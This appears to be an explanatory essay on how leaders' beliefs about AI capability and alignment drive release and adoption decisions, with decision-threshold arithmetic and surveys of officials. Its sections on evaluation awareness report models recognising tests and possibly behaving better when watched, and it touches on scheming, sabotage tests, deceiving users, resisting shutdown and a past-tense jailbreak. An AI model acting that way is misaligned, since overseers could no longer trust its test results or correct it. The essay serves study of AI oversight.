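# How Political Leaders' Beliefs About AI Alignment and Capability Shape Deployment Decisions

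## How a belief about an AI system becomes a decision to deploy it

Political leaders make two kinds of decision about artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In a *release decision*, they decide whether, when and to whom a developer may offer a model. These decisions mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can also reverse an earlier release, as when the US company Anthropic had to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In an *adoption decision*, leaders decide whether a government body will use an AI system in its own work, for example to check benefit claims or draft letters. The presidents, ministers and senior officials who make these decisions act on their beliefs about the systems, which they almost never test themselves.

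The two beliefs that matter most are about a system's *capability*, meaning what it can do when people use or prompt it well, and its *alignment*, meaning how far it pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, draws much the same distinction. Its glossary defines capability as what a system can do and treats alignment as a propensity, or what the system tends to do with those abilities. The two beliefs call for different evidence, because a single success shows that a model can do something, but even a long run of good behaviour doesn't establish what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

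A leader's decision to adopt an AI system also does not guarantee that anyone uses it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates three steps: an organisation buys a tool, a professional chooses to consult it regularly, and the professional then replaces an initial judgement with the tool's output. Its 16 interviews with American practitioners and researchers in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector are too few to show how common any attitude is, but they show that beliefs about capability and trustworthiness affect professionals' decisions as well as buyers'. One public-health interviewee compared AI-written social media posts to an intern's work and would not publish them unedited. Interviewees in all four fields had grown more positive about the tools with exposure.

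### Four errors and what they cost

A leader can overrate or underrate either property.

Leaders who overrate an AI system's capability usually end up buying something useless. According to Bengio and colleagues, some benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) let a model reach right answers by shortcuts, and some models have seen the questions in training. Their scores then overstate what the system can do in an office. This is probably the easiest of the four errors to discover because the staff who work with the system will notice, though the minister who bought it may not hear about it for some time.

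An official who underrates a model's capability, thinking it too weak to help an attacker, sees no reason to ask for *safeguards*, the measures that developers add to stop people misusing a system, so the model is released without them. Outdated information is enough to cause this error. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and they cite a doubling of such task lengths every seven months since 2019. Their evidence stops before December 2025. If the trend continued, an official relying on a year-old figure would underestimate the task length by a factor of more than three. Several developers took a more cautious approach in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological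 weapons.

When leaders overrate a system's alignment, it can do harm because people trust it with more access. People give a trusted system permissions they would deny to one they distrust, such as the authority to make payments. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect how much damage a misbehaving system can do: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what channels the system can reach, and what it has permission to do.

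When leaders underrate a system's alignment, they withdraw it needlessly or refuse to adopt something useful. This error is also the hardest to correct, because once a model is off the market, nobody can watch it behave well, and the official who withdrew it can always say that the withdrawal prevented harm.

### Four things officials mean by "alignment"

The word "alignment" causes some of the confusion. Researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals people intended it to pursue. This is the only technical meaning among the four in official use, and the one used here unless otherwise noted.

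Some officials use "aligned" to mean that a system is politically neutral and does not favour one party or one side of a moral dispute. Developers may intend neutrality, and researchers have studied how to train models to take account of several viewpoints at once, but a model could be even-handed about taxation and still falsify the results of its own work. Other officials mean that the system's safeguards resist misuse, where the danger comes from the user. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock little, to universal ones, which unlock nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Such a weakness does not show that the model has goals of its own, and a good filter on requests about weapons does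 not show that it is honest with ordinary users.

A fourth meaning is that the system serves the government's interests, including uses that the developer would rather forbid. The technical definition allows this reading because it leaves open whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues name developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as candidates. A government is a user, and the definition gives no rule for whom the model should obey when the government and the developer want different things.

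Suppose a model closely follows its developer's instructions, including one to decline certain military work, but a skilled user can jailbreak it. A researcher may well call the model aligned. A security official thinking of the jailbreak will call it misaligned and want it to refuse more. A defence official thinking of the refusals will also call it misaligned, but will want it to refuse less. A minister therefore learns very little from a memorandum that reports "alignment problems" without specifying them.

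### The decision rule

A simple rule shows how a belief turns into a decision. Let *p* be the probability, in the leader's judgement, that the system will behave acceptably once deployed. If it does, deployment yields a benefit *B*. If it does not, deployment costs *L*. Waiting costs *D*, which covers the service not provided, the market lost or the advantage a rival gains. On average, deployment is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and waiting is worth −*D*. Deployment is the better choice when

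*p* > (*L* − *D*) / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the *release threshold*, the probability of acceptable behaviour above which the decision-maker prefers deploying to waiting. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. With *B* = 10 and *L* = 90, a leader who thinks waiting does no harm (*D* = 0) has a threshold of 90/100, or 0.90. A leader who puts the harm from waiting at 20 has a threshold of 70/100, or 0.70. If both believe that *p* is 0.80, the first withholds the model and the second releases it. They disagree only about the harm from waiting, so going through the model's test results with them again will not settle the disagreement. If *D* is as large as *L*, the threshold falls to zero and evidence about alignment no longer affects the decision. The sentence on "imperfect alignment" in the Pentagon's 2026 AI memorandum is an argument of this kind about *D*.

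Several things raise *D*. Bengio and colleagues point to competition. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and governments may reason the same way about other countries. War could also raise *D*. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that time pressure and scarcity in smaller conflicts may lead the parties to deploy less aligned systems. The paper calls this plausible but highly conditional, because armed forces also want weapons that behave predictably and nobody knows how much safety measures will reduce the performance of future models.

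*L* depends on whose losses are counted. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company may leave some of them out. If a developer would bear only 40 of the 90 units of loss, its threshold is 40/50, or 0.80, assuming that waiting causes no loss. At *p* = 0.85, that developer can recommend release in good faith, while a minister who has to answer for all 90 units should still decline. An adviser's honest "yes" therefore depends on the adviser's own *L* and *D* as well as the evidence. Leaders would do better to ask advisers for the probability and apply their own *L* and *D* to it.

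Leaders can also choose an option between release and refusal, such as restricting a model to vetted users. That might cut *L* from 90 to 30 and *B* from 10 to 6, which lowers the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.83. The same rule applies to adopting a system if *p* stands for the chance that the system does the job acceptably, which depends on capability as much as alignment.

### Who supplies the probability

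Leaders get their estimate of *p* from *intermediaries*, the people, companies and documents through which they learn about the system. These include scientific advisers, vendors, rival firms, outside evaluators and written reports. Leaders rely on them partly because they are short of time, but even a leader with unlimited time would need them because of what Bengio and colleagues describe as an information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, partly for legitimate commercial and security reasons. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to check, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies' best internal systems are also more advanced than the ones they sell.

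Even a model's developers cannot reliably explain why it produced a particular output. They also cannot give a quantified assurance that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, whereas engineers in some older safety-critical industries must give such assurances about their systems.

Some governments have set up their own testing bodies, but these also depend on AI companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, and the US Commerce Department has a similar centre, CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of current AI governance, UK AISI cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. If a company declines to give access before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament. This dependence also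 affects the institute's own tests on a smaller scale. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), they could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5.

### What a clean test report is worth

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model's capability, alignment or safeguards. How much its result should influence a leader depends on how often a bad system would have passed, a figure that summaries rarely include.

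Suppose a leader starts with a probability *p* of 0.80 that a system is aligned. For simplicity, "aligned" here means "will behave acceptably". Suppose also that an aligned system passes a certain test 95% of the time and a misaligned one 20% of the time. Out of 100 such cases, 76 involve an aligned system that passes (0.80 × 0.95) and 4 involve a misaligned system that passes (0.20 × 0.20), so a report that the model passed raises *p* to 76/80, or 0.95. Now suppose the misaligned system can tell when it is being tested and behaves well during the test, so that it passes 80% of the time. The 4 cases become 16, and the same report raises *p* only to 76/92, or about 0.83.

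An intermediary can also weaken a report by choosing which results to forward. For example, a vendor might run three independent tests of the reliable kind and forward one clean result. An aligned system will nearly always pass at least one of the three, but a misaligned system will also do so with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The forwarded result therefore raises *p* only to 0.89, although a leader who doesn't know about the other two tests will put it at 0.95.

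| What the leader learns | *p* afterwards | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.80 | wait | deploy |
| One clean result; a misaligned system passes 20% of the time | 0.95 | deploy | deploy |
| One clean result; a misaligned system passes 80% of the time | 0.83 | wait | deploy |
| One clean result that a vendor picked from three tests | 0.89 | wait | deploy |
| All three results, all clean | 0.998 | deploy | deploy |
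| All three results, one clean and two failed | 0.07 | wait | wait |

The last two rows show some of what the vendor's selection hides. In both, the whole file would leave the leader close to certain, though two clean results and one failure would put *p* at only about 0.85. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a model recognises all three as tests for the same reason, three clean results may be little stronger evidence than one.

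The same arithmetic gives the value of a test. A leader with a threshold of 0.90 and a belief of 0.80 would withhold the model without a test. The reliable test comes back clean in 80 cases out of 100, and release at *p* = 0.95 is then worth 5 units on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90). The test is therefore worth 4 units (0.80 × 5), and the leader should accept a delay that loses up to that much. The test that misaligned systems pass 80% of the time is worth nothing to this leader, who would withhold the model whatever the result.

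### Evaluation awareness

Real tests can be weak, like the one in the example, because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use. How often models do this is still disputed.

It is well established that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell records of evaluations from records of real use, drawn from conversations and coding sessions. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. About 11% of the variation in the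 answers came from which model had written the real-use records, which the study corrects for. The ability is also hard to measure because a question that reveals it in one model can fail with another.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In the UK AISI study, Souly and colleagues found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied 15 models and found that the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of them. But models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available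 models and could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, though at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Anthropic's study of internal activity, summarised in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding, against under 1% of real conversations.

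The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research suppressed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, covert misbehaviour rose, and when they introduced such thoughts, it fell. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites similar experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and changed how often it complied with harmful requests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The intervention experiments are the stronger evidence that awareness *can* change behaviour, since the researchers manipulated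 the cause, but they do not show how much it does so in an ordinary evaluation.

The dispute directly affects *p*. Suppose that a misaligned model recognises the reliable test of the earlier example three times in four. If it always behaves well when it does, it passes 80% of the time, and a clean report leaves the leader's *p* at 0.83. If it changes its behaviour in only a third of those cases, it passes 40% of the time and *p* comes to just over 0.90, barely enough for the stricter leader to release it. No published figure establishes which is closer to the truth for a given frontier model. Heidari and colleagues report that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

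The UK AISI study is a fair example of what a careful evaluator can offer instead. Souly and colleagues placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They copied the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant to make the setting convincing. On ordinary tasks the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use, with the best model right 62% of the time, but they could still tell on the sabotage tasks. The researchers found no sabotage in any of the models, although two of them often refused the work. They caution that a model might sabotage only when it was highly confident of not being caught, and that they tested a limited set of scenarios. A minister's briefing may have room only for the finding of no sabotage, without these caveats.

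Averaging over more tests does not help if all of them look like tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like real use. In their example, also invented, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, well over the limit. They also prove that an average score over both conditions cannot reveal the differential, because a model that behaves well in every test and never in use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

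### Deciding before the evidence is in

Evaluation awareness is one part of what Bengio and colleagues call the *evaluation gap*, the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict usefulness or risk after release. Much of the gap has other causes. In one study they cite, language models with extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. The software around a model can also affect results. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a stress test in which the same supporting software raised one model to the top of a scale and left another unchanged. A good result for a model is therefore limited evidence about the system a vendor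 has built around it. Leaders can overestimate or underestimate capability, because benchmarks often overstate practical usefulness and dangerous abilities can go undetected until after release.

A leader might respond by waiting for better evidence, but Bengio and colleagues describe an *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their effects arrives, so acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Their review does not recommend either. Under the decision rule, waiting is worthwhile when it is likely to bring a result that could change the decision. The case for waiting is stronger when a release is hard to undo, as with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and nobody can recall.

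Some developers try to settle the decision in advance. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which typically state that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company will add specified protections or hold the model back. Such a commitment reduces some of the pressure at release. But Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk threshold, and outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited. An official who relies on a framework still has to judge how likely the harm is and how much harm would be too much.

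## What surveys and experiments show about how officials learn about AI

Some studies of how officials learn about AI measure engagement, such as whether an official clicked on a link or attended a webinar. Others measure officials' stated beliefs, and a few track what officials sponsor or vote for. These measures can give different results, because an official can click on a link without changing any belief and can vote for a bill out of party loyalty. Most of the research covers American legislators, who write rules about AI but rarely decide whether a particular system is released or purchased.

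### What gets officials' attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes legislators engage with AI policy. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning the message each office received. Some messages contained a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, for comparison, gave only background on the think tank. One story, as they later described it, was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another was about competition between the US and China.

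The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison group and stories raised it by 34%, but the researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so they don't show what share of offices responded. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition in both parties. Offices in well-resourced legislatures responded more, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The legislatures with the fewest staff were therefore harder to reach, though they probably need outside information most.

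Stories may help get lawmakers' attention in other fields too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use, with and without personal stories. The recipients had already championed the subject, so the result may not hold for officials new to it.

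Schiff and Schiff measured engagement, not whether anyone's beliefs about AI changed. Their result shows that a good story is as likely as a fact sheet to get an adviser or campaigner a hearing, but a story is often poor evidence of how frequently a system fails. Suppose police use a face-matching tool 100,000 times a year. If one use in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, there will be about 100 such arrests, and at one in 10,000 there will be about ten. A campaigner looking for a story will find one in either case, so hearing it barely helps a legislator tell the better tool from the worse one, and it is useful only to a legislator who thought such an arrest could not happen.

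### What officials expect of AI

The best evidence on officials' beliefs comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The survey organisation CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. In spring 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 524 officials completed the survey, and a year later 504 did. Officials in the second survey were much gloomier about AI's long-term effects and more supportive of regulation.

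| Share of local officials who… | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| think government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| think so, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| think so, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The two waves questioned separate samples, so they show a shift among officials as a group but not that any individual official changed their mind. The party mix does not explain the rise in support for regulation, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who favour regulation less. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences during the year.

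Officials' specific expectations changed much less. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects on surveillance, jobs, health, the economy and war between 2025 and 2050. Across both waves, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. Answers differed somewhat by education, gender, age and party, but the difference between the two years was not statistically significant. Officials apparently became more worried about AI in general without clearly expecting different harms from it. But each respondent saw only half to two-thirds of these questions, so the survey could have missed small changes.

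More than half of the officials also did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter answered "I don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to learn more.

Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of what AI would do but disagreed about what government should do about it. They resemble the two leaders who agreed on *p* but had different release thresholds, so more evidence about AI may not settle their dispute.

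State legislators gave similar answers before ChatGPT appeared. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) followed up the email experiment with a survey in December 2021. Of the 7,355 state legislators invited, only 129 offices, or about 2%, replied, from 44 states. Among them, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait. When they had to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one calling its benefits tremendous and its risks manageable. The sample resembles all state legislators in most respects, but it has too many Republicans (65%, against 54%). The bigger problem is that legislators who answer an email about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't.

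Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics and international bodies. On narrower questions, both parties ranked academics second on ethical issues and third on security and competitiveness. If one party's legislators hear mostly from companies and the other's mostly from universities, their estimates of the same system could differ even if they all weigh evidence in the same way.

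Official documents present AI more favourably than the surveys do. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published any. The reports stressed benefits over risks in one economic sector after another, and most of their discussion of risk was brief and unspecific. Committee members negotiate what a report says, so it may not match what any of them believes, but it is the document that a governor's staff are likely to read.

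One attempt to map the views of members of Congress used AI models instead of a questionnaire. Its author had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search for every member's public statements and had GPT-4o score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. About 20 members were scored as taking it seriously, with no obvious split between the parties. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members. These scores are weak evidence of belief, because politicians speak for effect and the author checked only some of the scores by hand. In addition, one member was counted as taking AGI seriously after calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who doesn't expect AGI could also say.

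### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Jacobson and colleagues also studied decisions by examining four AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. They argue that legislators divide by party when a debate ties AI to an issue the parties already disagree on, and that a bill's sponsors can sometimes avoid this by describing the problem differently.

In 2019, Idaho passed a law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents answered that the bias was speculative, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers said that the existing bail system was itself unfair. The sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement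 to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the vote about whether the legislators believed that the software was biased.

In 2021, Colorado's legislature considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. Six academics testified in favour of a 2022 bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, which had only two opponents. More Republicans voted for this bill, including some who had opposed the insurance bill.

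Academic testimony may have helped, which would fit the survey result that both parties will listen to academics on specific questions. But the two bills also differed in subject and in how many businesses opposed them, so comparing them cannot isolate the academics' effect. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only bills that passed for their four cases, because enacted bills leave fuller records. Bills that failed might show that expert testimony made no difference.

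### Whether evidence changes officials' minds

A common worry about politicians is that they engage in *motivated reasoning*, accepting evidence that supports what they already want to believe and finding fault with the rest. If so, a minister who wants to cut costs would believe a vendor's test results too readily, and one who distrusts technology companies would dismiss good results.

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the US and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, both when the findings were more welcome to Republicans and when they were more welcome to Democrats. Lee compared officials who had seen the findings with others who had not, and also compared the same officials before and after seeing them. One explanation Lee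 considers is that elected officials, unlike ordinary voters, have a reason to get the facts right because their decisions affect constituents.

Who delivers the information also matters. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first, 81 legislators in a southern state were randomly assigned to meet a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, a member of the legislature's own staff, or nobody. Both briefers gave the same information about bills to help veterans. Legislators put their names to 16.3% of the bills when nobody briefed them, 13.5% when the campaigner did and 26.7% when the staff member did. Part of that gap arose because the staff member drew more popular bills by chance. After adjusting for this, the staff member's effect was about 4 percentage points, and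 the campaigner had no detectable effect.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed legislators to ask for supportive posts on Twitter. In two of these, all of the roughly 200 legislators got the request, and a random half on each issue also got a one-page research report. In the last experiment, the lobbyist emailed only about half of the legislators. Neither the reports nor the emails had a detectable effect, but fewer than 4% of legislators posted in any group, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. The comparison in the first experiment is more informative, although it involved only one campaigner and one staff member, and legislators may have found one of them more convincing. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are willing to learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

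Lee's result probably applies to AI where experts largely agree, as they do on some questions of capability. If a model has repeatedly completed a certain kind of programming task under good conditions, an official can learn that as they would any other expert finding. The result is less likely to apply to alignment. Researchers still disagree about how much evaluation awareness distorts test results, so an official often has no established finding to adopt, and the disagreement makes it easier for a motivated reader to choose the view they already prefer.

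Caution about lobbyists should also extend to AI companies, which have an obvious interest in the decision. However, a legislator who distrusted the college lobbyists could look up the programme or ask a colleague who knew it. The developer of an unreleased AI model often holds the only detailed evidence about it, so a cautious official has to choose between relying on an interested party and deciding without that evidence.

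### Where Congress gets technical advice

Congress once had its own source of such advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* recounts that Congress created the office in 1972 and that it produced about 750 reports for congressional committees over 23 years. A board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. At the time, it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

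The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take on part of the old office's work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was better than nothing but not a full replacement for the old office.

Company briefings and outside fellows fill much of the gap. In one year, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, although Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI. Fellowship programmes such as Horizon and TechCongress place technical experts in congressional offices. Critics object that some of these programmes have links to the technology industry. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs its own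 fellowship for conservative staff, said aides had come to him because their boss wanted "to do something on AI" and had given them no other direction.

These arrangements supply knowledge, but they don't give Congress a reliable way to find out what an adviser has left out. Kosar wants a broker who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told". For example, a vendor might run three tests and forward only the one that found no problems. A fellow from industry may know better than anyone on the committee to ask about the other two, but may also be less inclined to ask.

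A few members have tried to learn about AI themselves. Representative Don Beyer has been taking classes in AI and learning to write code, and told the Springfield News-Sun that the classes had helped him understand problems such as bias and unreliable data. Very few legislators will have time for that. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment. According to Transformer, Germany was one of the first countries to release a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT appeared.

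### What an advocacy group learned from briefing parliamentarians

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is the most detailed account of officials learning about AI in person. It describes Leticia García Martínez's meetings with members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

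She judged that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks. A member of the House of Commons usually has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituency work, so few offices have anyone to follow the subject. Several parliamentarians told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

García Martínez found that when she told parliamentarians AI might cause human extinction, they asked how. She had more success when she first showed them a 2023 statement on that risk and its signatories, including the heads of leading AI companies and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has since briefed Congress. Some replied that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. She answered that independent scientists and former employees had given the same warnings,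 in some cases at great personal sacrifice.

A busy parliamentarian who cannot assess a technical argument can reasonably consider who makes it and what they stand to gain. But a list of signatories shows only that some prominent experts take a risk seriously, not how many experts disagree or how likely the harm is.

García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them to staff alone. About one in three of the parliamentarians she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. The campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026, and Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 125 in July. lgonza calculates in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that about 48.5% of politicians who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. Two members of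 a group that works with ControlAI wrote that assessment, and they declare the conflict of interest.

These figures come from an advocate and describe a self-selected audience. Parliamentarians who accept a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, and there was no comparison group that heard a different briefing or none. The signature is also hard to interpret. The campaign statement notes the experts' warning, says that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian who favours regulation but thinks the danger remote could sign it sincerely.

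García Martínez writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, members began introducing her to colleagues and found it easier to join because people they trusted already had. Later signers may therefore have relied more on trust in colleagues than on their own judgement about AI, so the 125 signatures may represent far fewer independent assessments.

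The briefings have led to some legislative action. In March 2026 eleven members of the Commons backed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, against superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes, however, that bills of this type rarely become law.

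Most of ControlAI's meetings were with ordinary members of the legislatures, while companies concentrated on ministers, who are closer to the decisions. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters in official disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one, and Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, against 28 for everyone outside the industry. Ministers are therefore most likely to have heard the industry's account of an AI system. The count does not show that anyone was misled, since ministers need to meet the companies whose products the government may buy or regulate.

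### Chatbots as a source of officials' views

Officials now also learn from AI systems directly. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. In the survey, 27% said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policy (42%) or for writing and editing (40%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% against 57%) and less likely to avoid it in their daily work (5% against 13%).

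Axios gives no details of how Penta found its respondents, so the rise of ten percentage points indicates the direction of change more reliably than its size. The answers are also self-reported, and people cannot always tell which source shaped a view. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a bill may adopt its framing of the issue without counting that as influence.

A chatbot is an unusual intermediary because it is also an example of the technology the official has to judge. When an official asks one about AI policy, the answer comes from a product whose developer the policy will affect. Using the chatbot also gives the official a first-hand impression of its capability, which can mislead in either direction. One parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Someone with that experience will underrate what a skilled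 user can do with a frontier model. An official who drafts speeches with a chatbot every day has better evidence about drafting, but almost none about whether the system would stay within its limits if it had access to a payment system.

### What officials believe about alignment

The surveys above asked mainly about AI's effects on society and about policy, and the experiments tested how officials respond to information in general. The available evidence on whether officials expect AI systems to behave as intended is largely anecdotal.

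García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without any engineer having programmed them to. Some people also assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, when it need only work out that deception serves its goal. Someone with either belief would put *p* too high, because they would expect a well-meaning company to have removed any bad behaviour. Another parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company was developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. This belief also raises *p*, and no test result would correct it because it is about the company rather than the system.

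At least one American legislator has worried about the opposite problem. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 where the Republican John McGuire expressed concern that an AI system might reach a moral conclusion of its own and stop US forces from taking lethal action. A researcher might want to know whether the developer had intended such a refusal, but McGuire saw the refusal as dangerous either way.

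An experiment could measure these beliefs much more directly. Researchers could tell officials that a model had passed a safety test, and tell a random half of them that a misaligned model would pass the same test 80% of the time. All the officials would estimate the probability that the model was aligned before and after receiving this information. As in the earlier example, an official in that half who started at 0.80 should move only to about 0.83, not to 0.95. If both groups gave similar answers, officials would be treating the pass as a fact about the model without considering how good the test was.

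## Australia's Robodebt scheme: what ministers were told about an automated system

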